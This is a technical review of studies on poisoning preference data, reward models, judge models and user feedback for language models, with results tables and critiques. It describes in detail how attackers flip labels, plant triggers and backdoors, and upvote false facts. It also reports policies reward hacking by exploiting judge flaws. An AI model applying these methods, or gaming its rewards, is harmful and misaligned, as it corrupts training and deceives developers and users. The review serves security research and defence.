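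An attack does not necessarily become harder when a model's features change during training. Kusaka and colleagues showed that, in the worst case for the developer, the network learns features that leave the attacker only one number to match instead of thousands, so the attack can need far fewer flips. They consider this case too pessimistic, since such features may not exist and training might not find them. When they chose flips using a model's initial features and then trained the whole model with DPO, the attack with fewer flips still made answers longer, though where it cut the most flips, the increase was 27% instead of 55%.

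The methods for choosing flips also assume a well-informed attacker. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the features, and Kusaka and colleagues assume the attacker can see the whole labeled dataset and change any label. Someone who steals or hosts a dataset might have this access, but a hired rater sees only the comparisons they are given.

A rater could attack the brand without any of these calculations, because the brand is visible in the text and the rater could vote against it every time. But a rater who labels a random tenth of the dataset would see only about ten of the 100 brand comparisons and could reverse about seven favourable labels, which would lower the weight from 0.85 to 0.53. The rater would need to control about 29% of all labels to bring the weight to zero, and 57% to reverse it.

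## Experiments that poisoned preference data

When a reward model's features are fixed, flipping a few dozen labels can reverse what it learns about a rare feature. Training a whole language model also changes the features, so researchers have mostly measured the effect of poisoned preferences by experiment. They alter part of a public preference dataset, train an open model on the altered dataset, and compare it with one trained on the clean data.

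### Early attacks on the reward model

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with harmful requests on any subject. Their attacker was a rater who could add a trigger to some prompts and mark the more harmful answer as better. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues studied the same kind of backdoor in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) and estimated that it needed a poisoning rate of about 4%.

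Hired raters can rarely edit prompts, and Kusaka and colleagues think the most realistic attacker is a rater who controls only the labels. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested such an attacker on Meta's LLaMA-7B, using a dataset of answers compared for harmlessness. The developer trains the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by the token.

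The attacker starts with the comparisons that the shorter answer won. To avoid damaging the model's safety, they keep only those where a clean reward model gives the two answers similar scores. They then flip those whose answers differ most in length, up to 5% of the dataset. The "random" row in the table gives the results when Wang and colleagues instead flipped a random selection of the comparisons that the shorter answer won.

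| Labels | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Average length of the policy's answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63 tokens | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, random | 46.1% | 74 tokens | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, chosen | 50.2% | 86 tokens | 9.9% |
| 5% flipped, chosen without the safety filter | 51.7% | 116 tokens | 16.7% |

With chosen flips, the model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for random flips.

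Flipping labels can only reward something that already appears in the answers. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore injects new pairs to make models praise or criticise a particular name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, without needing a trigger. A language model rewrites good answers to mention the name with the chosen sentiment, and the attacker marks these as better than answers that raters had rejected. Further pairs train the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the opposite sentiment. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and 3,500 pairs to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit votes.

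The table shows how often the reward model preferred a rewritten answer to the good answer it was based on, averaged over six names.

| Dataset and sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, praise | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% |

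Accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained it with three rounds of best-of-N. In each round, the policy writes 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the winners. They counted an attack as successful if the share of top-ranked answers with the name and the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10%. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. Ten of the 12 attacks aimed at praise put the name into at least 95% of answers, but none of those aimed at criticism reached that level.

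### From reward model to policy

Best-of-N training can amplify a rare behaviour. If each answer has a probability p of mentioning the name, the probability that at least one of 32 answers mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)³².

The chance that at least one sampled answer contains the name is 3% when p is 0.1%, 28% when p is 1%, and 82% when p is 5.3%. A reward model that always favours the name will pick such an answer whenever there is one, and the next round of fine-tuning then makes the name more common.

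Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when the policy already mentioned the name in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. They inferred that an attacker who poisons only the reward model would probably fail unless a clean policy mentions the name about that often. However, they did not test such an attacker. In all 24 attacks, they also added the rewritten answers to the instruction-tuning data, where these made up 2.3% or 5.1% of the examples.

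The formula suggests a lower starting share might be enough. If the reward model always picked the name and the policy exactly matched the name's frequency in its training data, a share of 0.06% would grow to about 2% after one round, 46% after two, and nearly 100% after three. Actual growth was slower, and in most experiments one round roughly doubled the share. The 5.3% figure may therefore reflect the strength of these reward models and the number of rounds more than a general limit.

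The researchers did approximate the opposite case, a poisoned policy with a clean reward model. The clean reward model rarely picked answers with the name until most of the candidates contained it. Using separate data for instruction tuning and for the reward model would therefore make this attack harder.

A preference for longer answers doesn't face this obstacle, because some of a policy's answers are always longer than others. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the chosen flips left the reward model with almost no preference about length, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. Without the safety filter, the reward model preferred longer answers only slightly more often (51.7% instead of 50.2%), but the policy's answers were 84% longer than the clean model's. How often a reward model prefers one kind of answer therefore poorly predicts how much a policy will change. Wang and colleagues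 suggest that their attack is weaker because it can't affect reinforcement learning directly, but they did not test a more direct attack.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on reward models in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, using LLaMA-7B and about 30,000 comparisons for harmlessness. The attacker chooses one answer to promote and flips the comparisons in which the losing answer most resembles it. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for the answer that originally scored lowest to score at least as high as all the others. The attack was easier on this dataset because many of its comparisons contain identical answers.

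Wu and colleagues then trained a policy with the poisoned reward model. The policy chose the promoted answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. Most of the attack's effect on the reward model seems to have carried over to the policy, but the comparison is rough. In the policy test, they promoted a randomly chosen answer instead of the worst-rated one, reported no result for 0.3% of labels flipped, and ran the experiment only once. The attack was much less effective outside language. In two of three simulated robot tasks, it succeeded only just over 50% of the time even with 10% of labels flipped.

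### DPO and two-step training

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether the lack of a separate reward model makes DPO easier to poison. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each and 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. Their attacker adds a trigger to some prompts and swaps the labels, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack.

To choose which pairs to poison, the attacker first trains a copy of the model on the clean data and calculates the margin between the two answers in each pair. They then poison the pairs with the largest margins, where a flip conflicts most with what the clean model learned. The table shows how harmful GPT-4 rated the poisoned Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger, on a scale from 1 to 5.

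| Share poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Chosen, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Chosen, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that flipping 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, is enough to poison DPO. Their table supports this only after several passes through the data. After two passes, chosen flips at 0.5% scored about the same as random ones. By a second measure, based on a clean reward model, 0.5% chosen flips after five passes had a smaller effect than 4% random flips. On Mistral 7B, the effect by that measure was nearly three times as large at 1% as at 0.5%.

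Random poisoning had to reach about 4% to 5% of the data to work against either DPO or PPO, so it showed no clear difference between them. The evidence that DPO is more vulnerable therefore comes from attacks that choose which pairs to flip. Rando and Tramèr had also tried picking the pairs with the largest difference in reward. Pathmanathan and colleagues say this did not help against PPO, and they suspect that PPO's two-step learning protects the policy from carefully chosen flips.

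Other results suggest that there is no general rule. Wang and colleagues also used PPO, and the flips they selected worked clearly better than random ones. But they wanted to change the length of answers and selected comparisons partly by length, whereas Rando and Tramèr wanted harmful answers and selected by reward. How best to choose flips may depend on the attacker's goal as much as on the training method. Nika and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from theory, that DPO can be the more resistant method, but their lower bound is uninformative for large datasets.

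Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison with a smaller β, the penalty that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. A comparison between DPO and PPO could therefore reflect the settings as well as the method. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that changing DPO's loss function made only a moderate difference. Their attack lowered scores by an average of 30 points for a model trained with DPO, and by 23 to 29 points for models trained with four variants. One variant, rDPO, corrects for random label errors, but its scores still fell by 29 points.

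Even DPO does not turn every learned preference into behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which two models were trained on preference pairs, 10% of which favoured a negative view of AI when a prompt touched on the subject. The attack made such answers more common, but the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote themselves. A possible explanation is that the DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of two given answers change relative to each other, so it can fall while the preferred answer remains very unlikely.

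### Flipped labels and rewritten answers

Fu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison between flipping labels and supplying new text. They used DPO to train 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they rewrote the better answer in 3% of HH-RLHF's pairs to mention a chosen name or topic. In the other, they flipped 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked pairs whose answers were similar overall but differed in the quality they wanted to damage. Both attacks added a trigger to the poisoned prompts.

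The first four columns of figures show how many percentage points more often a model mentioned the name or topic when it saw the trigger, compared with a clean model. The last two show how far its helpfulness and honesty fell on a 100-point scale, as scored by a separate reward model.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Fall in helpfulness | Fall in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
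| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 49.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 48.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 49.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 53.1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 55.8 | 10.5 |

Yi-1.5-9B almost completely resisted the rewritten answers, but flipped labels damaged its helpfulness about as much as they did other models', so flipped labels were not generally the weaker attack. The table can't show which attack does more harm per example, because the two had different goals and used different datasets and poisoning rates. It does show that a model's resistance to one attack doesn't reliably predict its resistance to the other.

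The main limit on flipping is what the dataset contains. Fu and colleagues found Tesla in only 53 of the 160,800 rejected answers in HH-RLHF's training set. An attacker who can only flip labels could therefore promote the name in at most 53 pairs, or 0.03% of the data, whereas Fu and colleagues used about 4,800 by rewriting answers. Length, tone and harmfulness vary throughout a preference dataset, so an attacker targeting one of these has far more labels to flip. Wang and colleagues, for instance, flipped 5% of labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, and the share of the model's answers containing them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

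Some studies use "label flipping" for attacks that change more than the label. Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoor, like Fu and colleagues', needs a trigger in the prompt. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, they found it much harder to make the model generally harmful. Flipping a chosen 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. After a random 50% are flipped, the labels no longer indicate which answer is better, so this attack may mostly have erased the safety training.

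Different goals explain much of the gap between this result and Wu and colleagues' success at 0.3%. To make a model harmful on every subject, an attacker has to outweigh all the honest comparisons that favour safe answers, whereas promoting one answer or using a trigger means outweighing far fewer.

An attacker can sometimes avoid editing any text by using a word that already appears in many prompts as the trigger. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions that began with a common question word. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model on 70% of such questions, but the effect also spread to other prompts, where the poisoned model's answers were longer 54% of the time.

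The choice of trigger can matter as much as the choice of attack. Fu and colleagues tested eight triggers for making Llama-3-8B mention Tesla, and the share of responses that did so rose by 5 to 97 percentage points, depending on the trigger. Phrases that did not fit the conversation tended to work best, though a person checking the data would also notice them more easily. In another test, the trigger was a statement of the current year. The models behaved badly for the two years used in the poisoned pairs and for the next two, which they had not seen in training.

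The effect of poisoning also depends on the training stage. Fu and colleagues raised mentions in Llama-3-8B by an average of 43 points through preference training and 95 points through instruction tuning, using the same kind of rewritten answers. For Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, the increases were 4 and 86 points. Baumgärtner and colleagues' injected pairs seem very effective partly because their attacker also poisoned the instruction-tuning data.

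### Small models and simulated raters

These experiments show that poisoned preference data can change a language model while leaving its ordinary test results largely intact. They are much weaker evidence about how many labels an attacker would need to change in commercial training.

Fu and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and most of the other studies used models of about 7 to 13 billion. The effect of size was too inconsistent to extrapolate from. Rewritten answers worked much better on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 than on the 7-billion version, then somewhat less well on the 32-billion version. In the Yi family, the larger model was more resistant. Several of the studies also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas commercial developers may use other methods, mix in other data and train further afterwards.

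Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of a planted name grew exponentially with the poisoning rate, and they argue that even a small amount of poison can therefore have a dramatic effect. But exponential growth also means that the effect is small at low rates. Their fitted curve for Tesla in Llama-3-8B gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%, so halving an attacker's share of the data could greatly reduce the effect.

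The researchers in these studies simulated raters by editing a finished dataset, usually after reading all of it, so no real rater had to pass a company's quality checks. If the roughly 40 labelers who worked on InstructGPT had contributed equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of the labels, which is within the range of poisoning rates in these experiments. But one of 40 raters would see, on average, only about five of the 212 comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker selected.

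Someone who publishes a preference dataset, or runs a service that developers use for training, comes closer to having the access these studies assume. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels.

Simulated attacks may also understate how hard a real one would be to notice. Wu and colleagues point out that people disagree about preferences, so even a fall of more than 10 percentage points in a reward model's accuracy might look like ordinary disagreement.

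## Judge models trained on poisoned ratings

Developers now get many of their labels from language models because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and ranked seven answers to each prompt in Nectar, both preference datasets covered in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reports that judge models score a policy's answers during reinforcement learning, label data, filter out bad examples and check other annotations. Similar models rank competing chatbots, order search results and screen requests for harmful content.

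Many judges are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. Others are smaller models that a developer fine-tunes on rated answers. An attacker who can alter those ratings can poison the judge.

### One error repeated in every label

Suppose 40 annotators divide 100,000 comparisons equally, and in 1,000 of these the worse answer recommends a certain brand. One dishonest annotator would see about 25 of those 1,000 comparisons and could add at most about 25 wrong labels in the brand's favour.

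Suppose a judge model labels all 100,000 comparisons instead. The developer trained it on 10,000 ratings, 100 of which an attacker controlled. If the judge learned to choose the answer with the brand 90% of the time, it produces 900 wrong labels. It will produce another 900 in the next dataset of the same kind, without further work by the attacker.

These errors are also all in the same direction, unlike random ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped still reached 72% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flips. However, another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger sometimes caused collapse even when they were rare at first.

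### The BadJudge experiments

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in judge models. The attacker trains their own chatbot to include a trigger in every answer and wants the judge to give it a high score. The main judge was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on about 100,000 rated answers to give scores from 1 to 5. The attacker's chatbot, a version of Llama 3 8B, answered 80 test questions.

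Tong and colleagues defined three levels of access:

- With minimal access, the attacker plants text on the web but can't choose its rating or which pages the developer collects. They can still write good answers that contain the trigger and expect these to get high ratings.
- With partial access, a malicious annotator controls both the text and the rating, but not which examples they receive.
- With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison. This level stands for someone who distributes a judge with tampered weights, although the experiment still worked by poisoning training data.

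The table shows the chatbot's average score from a clean judge and from a poisoned one, when the poisoning rate was 10%.

| Access | Rare word as trigger | Biblical style as trigger | Unusual sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 to 2.33 | 1.55 to 1.24 | 1.39 to 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 to 2.96 | 2.38 to 4.62 | 1.38 to 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 to 4.90 | 1.77 to 4.00 | 1.77 to 4.71 |

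GPT-4o-mini gave the same chatbot's answers an average score of 1.6 to 1.7, so their quality explains little of the 4.90 score. With full access and the rare word, the poisoned judge gave 94% of the answers the top score.

The evidence for the web attack is much weaker. The abstract reports a 20% score inflation, which seems to refer to the one-point rise that the rare-word trigger produced on a five-point scale. The other two triggers slightly lowered the score.

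Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack gets stronger with more access. This is broadly true, but the biblical style worked better with partial access than with full access. The gap between 2.96 and 4.90 for the rare word is also surprisingly large. The training scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, so the annotator would already have changed about four-fifths of the ratings they received.

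The paper's headline result is that poisoning 1% of the training data, or about 1,000 examples, triples the attacker's score in a test that assumed full access. The text gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, but the detailed results list a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than double. They also show that the poisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 22.5% of clean answers, down from 45%, so a developer who tested the judge might have noticed a problem. At a poisoning rate of 10%, agreement stayed at 45%.

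A second kind of judge picks the better of two answers, as a preference label requires. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, this judge chose the attacker's chatbot over Google's Gemma 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. The other two triggers made it choose the attacker's chatbot less often, as did all three triggers when the attacker had only an annotator's access. The judges most like a source of preference labels were therefore hard to poison without full access.

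### Safety classifiers and document rankers

Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for a small safety classifier based on Llama. The classifier labeled 82.9% of the unsafe test prompts as safe, according to the results table, although the abstract gives 89% and another passage 83.9%. A clean classifier made this mistake on 45.0% of them, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 92.7%.

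The attack on a document ranker, which selects the documents a chatbot is given before it answers a question, had a clearer effect. After Tong and colleagues added a trigger to 20,000 of 200,000 training passages, the ranker put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean ranker.

### Averaging the weights of two judges

Simple ways of detecting the trigger did not work well. One method, which looks for words that make a text less predictable, flagged 94% of the inputs with the rare word but also 83% of the clean ones. Tong and colleagues also had a larger model check whether a judge's written feedback contradicted its score. This check caught 26% of the inputs with the rare word and wrongly flagged 78% of the clean ones.

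The most effective defence was model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point:

merged weights = ½ × (weights of judge A) + ½ × (weights of judge B).

Suppose only judge A has the backdoor. Averaging the two judges' weights keeps the skills that both learned but halves the weight changes that make A respond to the trigger. If the effect on the output also halves, the backdoor may stop working. For example, if a bad answer puts the top score's logit 2 points below the highest other logit, and the trigger adds 3 points, the top score ends up ahead by 1. After merging, the trigger adds only 1.5 points, which leaves the top score behind by 0.5.

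Tong and colleagues merged the judge that gives scores with the judge that compares answers. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word, merging reduced the attacker's average score from 4.90 to 1.62, and the merged judge gave no answers the top score. Further training on clean data reduced the average only to 2.79. Merging also needs little computation, and some developers already use it to combine the two kinds of judge.

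The halving argument does not fully explain this result, because both judges were poisoned. If both had learned the backdoor through the same changes, averaging would have kept it intact. Perhaps the changes differed because the judges had learned different tasks.

Merging worked much less well when the merged model compared answers. It still chose the attacker's chatbot 58.8% of the time, down from 95% but far above the clean judge's 22.5%. The claim that merging reduces attack success to nearly zero therefore applies only to judges that give scores.

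Other work supports merging as a defence mainly against attackers who do not expect it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) had already proposed merging as a way to remove backdoors from language models without retraining. But *BadMerging* (2024), which Tong and colleagues cite to explain why merging dilutes a backdoor, mainly describes a backdoor designed to survive merging. None of the defences tested in that paper stopped it. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) extends such attacks to merged language models. No later study appears to have repeated the test on poisoned judges.

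### Who produces the trigger

An attacker can easily show a judge the trigger when they write the text it reads, such as a prompt sent to a safety classifier or a document on the web, or when they submit their own chatbot to a leaderboard. To lower a competitor's score, however, the attacker has to get the competitor's chatbot to produce the trigger. Tong and colleagues suggest this could happen if the competitor downloads sabotaged weights.

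The trigger can also be in the question or the scoring instructions. In Tong and colleagues' tests, the judge gave the top score to 60% of answers when the trigger was in the question and 67.5% when it was in the instructions. But a trigger in a question would raise the scores of every chatbot that answers it, so it would give the attacker's chatbot little advantage. It might not affect reinforcement learning much either, since many methods compare a policy's answers to the same prompt with one another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that a judge's errors were harmless in training when they preserved the ranking of the answers.

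As with the planted names in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on the poisoned judge's scores has to produce the trigger itself. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied when this happens. They used judges with natural flaws, such as accepting a mathematics answer that consists of a single bracket. They predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from

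exposure = answers per training step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

The policy wrote 256 answers per step. In the 12 main training runs where it exploited a flaw, it always exploited the flaw with the highest exposure first. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs.

Suppose a policy writes a rare word in one answer in a million. In 300 training steps of 256 answers each, it writes 76,800 answers, so the word will probably never appear and a backdoor triggered by it will have no effect. But if 2% of the policy's answers already have a certain style, and the poisoned judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 4.6 accepted answers per step. A common feature is therefore a much more dangerous trigger in training than a rare word, although it is also more likely to appear in a developer's tests.

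An attacker can make a rare trigger more common by also poisoning the instruction-tuning data, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did. Lyu and colleagues had to do something similar because their policy almost never produced the patterns on its own. After they added two patterns to 3% to 3.8% of 2,000 fine-tuning examples, the policy learned to exploit one of them in all six runs. These results come from one small policy that solved mathematics problems, and in the main runs it exploited flaws only on hard problems.

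### From a poisoned judge to a trained policy

Few researchers have tested whether poison in a judge's training data carries over to a policy trained on the judge's labels. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and listed only two attacks on judges before deployment. One is BadJudge, which measured the judges' decisions but did not train a policy on them. The other changes a judge's instructions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a policy against a poisoned reward model but also trains the policy on the same poisoned data, so the reward model's effect is hard to isolate.

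Other experiments show what could happen if the backdoor works and the policy finds it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave answers a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Their policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. They suspect the policy rarely produced the feature in the other two. The self-praise bonus reduced the policy's score on a health benchmark to 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without it.

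The damage depends on how producing the trigger changes the rest of the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, altered a program that checks arithmetic so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. One word was a polite opening, which the policy added to otherwise normal answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The other word was the name of a programming language. The policy began to write code and invent the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

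If the judge labels a fixed set of answers, a policy doesn't have to find the trigger itself. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested this by rewriting a judge's instructions without changing its weights. The new instructions looked reasonable, and the judge did slightly better on the benchmark used to check it. But its agreement with human raters fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on a different set of questions about helpfulness, and from 69.8% to 62.7% on a set about harmlessness.

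Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train models on the judge's labels. An independent judge preferred the model trained under the altered instructions to the one trained under the original instructions in only 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. This is the closest evidence that a corrupted judge can pass its errors on to a policy, but it does not show how many poisoned ratings would have the same effect.

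Using several judges may not solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues gave the altered instructions to three judges and took a majority vote, the loss of agreement shrank from 9.5 to 5.8 percentage points on the helpfulness questions, but only from 7.1 to 7.0 on harmlessness. Judges also share many errors without an attack. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, their votes contain about as much information as those of

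10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel should still help if an attacker has poisoned only one of its members. If all the judges learned from the same poisoned ratings, they may all respond to the same trigger.

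## User feedback as training data

Judge models have replaced some human ratings, but companies also collect ratings from the people who use their products. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, the company can make a training example from the user's prompt, the model's answer and the user's rating, which serves as the label.

### From a click to a training example

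Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe ChatGPT's feedback buttons in *Constraining Participation*. In May 2023, users could rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, or ask for a second answer and mark it as better, worse or about the same. Comparing two answers produces a preference pair, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on answers that users had flagged as false, combined with other labeled comparisons. GPT-4 then invented facts less often than GPT-3.5.

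OpenAI may train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users rate. It stores them for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using them.

A company has more control over paid annotation than over user feedback. It chooses the annotators' tasks, knows who they are, and can give the same comparison to several people. Users write their own prompts and decide which answers to rate, and usually nobody else rates the same conversation. The company may also know little about the person behind an account. A dishonest user can ask about a chosen brand in every conversation instead of waiting to be assigned a useful comparison, as a dishonest annotator must.

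### Spam reports and coordinated ratings

Gmail learned from user feedback long before chatbots did. Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen described the system in *The War Against Spam* (2007). Google used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to help set each sender's reputation score and to learn new filtering rules.

Many users rarely or never clicked either button, so Google also had to decide how to label the messages they hadn't marked. Suppose 10,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 30% report it. If the filter counts every unreported message as legitimate, it gets 7,000 wrong labels and 3,000 right ones. The majority label is wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to choose training messages that avoided this problem.

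Spammers added deliberate errors to these accidental ones by reporting their own mail as "not spam", and they could do so from many accounts. Taylor and colleagues noted that spammers were already creating thousands of accounts automatically and getting people to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this.

Bursztein also describes the opposite attack, in which people use feedback to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Such a campaign is data poisoning only if a model later trains on the ratings, but it shows that people will organise to submit false ratings.

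Microsoft's chatbot Tay is harder to classify, because a chatbot can repeat its users' offensive statements without any change to its weights.

### Learning from single ratings

DPO and ordinary reward models learn from pairs of answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) to learn from such single ratings. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, and KTO treats ratings in a similar way.

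For each rated answer, KTO measures how much more likely it has become since training began. It compares this change with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. The loss falls when an upvoted answer rises above the reference point or a downvoted answer drops below it. If the model changes its behaviour indiscriminately, the reference point rises too, and the loss barely falls. The model therefore has to learn what made the upvoted answers better.

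With the default settings, the loss for an upvoted answer is

1 − σ(β(r − z)),

where r = log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) is the change in the answer's log probability, z is the reference point, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. For a downvoted answer, r and z swap places. Suppose β is 1, z is 0, and training has doubled the probability of an upvoted answer. The loss is then 0.33. If the user had clicked thumbs-down instead, it would be 0.67.

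In KTO, flipping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down turns a loss of L into 1 − L, so one flipped rating raises the loss by at most 1. In DPO, a flip adds the whole margin to the loss, and the margin has no upper limit. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the KTO curve flattens at both ends, so ratings that strongly contradict what the model has learned have little effect on training. They expect this to help with mistaken ratings. However, every answer starts with r and z at 0, where the curve is steepest, so a false rating has its full effect early in training.

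KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the examples of good answers. A company can therefore train on cheap, unbalanced feedback without paying anyone to compare answers.

### Planting a false fact with thumbs

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that users can teach a model a new falsehood even though they can reward only what it already writes. The attacker phrases a request so that the model is likely to give a false answer, then upvotes that answer when it appears.

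The attack works best when the request resembles the question that other people will ask later, so that the change carries over to them. The request should also produce the false answer often, but not every time.

A simple case shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the model can give only two answers to the request, and it gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote the false answer in a share p of attempts. Early in training, each upvote shifts the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already nearly certain can't become much likelier. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to

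p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. If p is 1% or 99%, the effect is about 25 times smaller.

Hilel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using facts about invented things. They trained it for one pass over 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback and stood in for ratings by honest users. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions and counted it as agreeing with an invented fact if it gave the false answer a higher probability than an ordinary one.

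| Attacker | Agreement with the invented fact |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| User with a basic request | 51% |
| User whose request includes the later question | 65% |
| Someone who can write training examples directly | 97% |

Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, compared with 63.2% before training, so that test would have given little warning.

An invented fact is an easy target because no honest user has rated anything about it. Hilel and colleagues therefore also tested four false news reports about Apple, the US stock market, interest rates and unemployment. They varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings and trained 240 models for each combination. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, agreement generally reached 75% to 87%.

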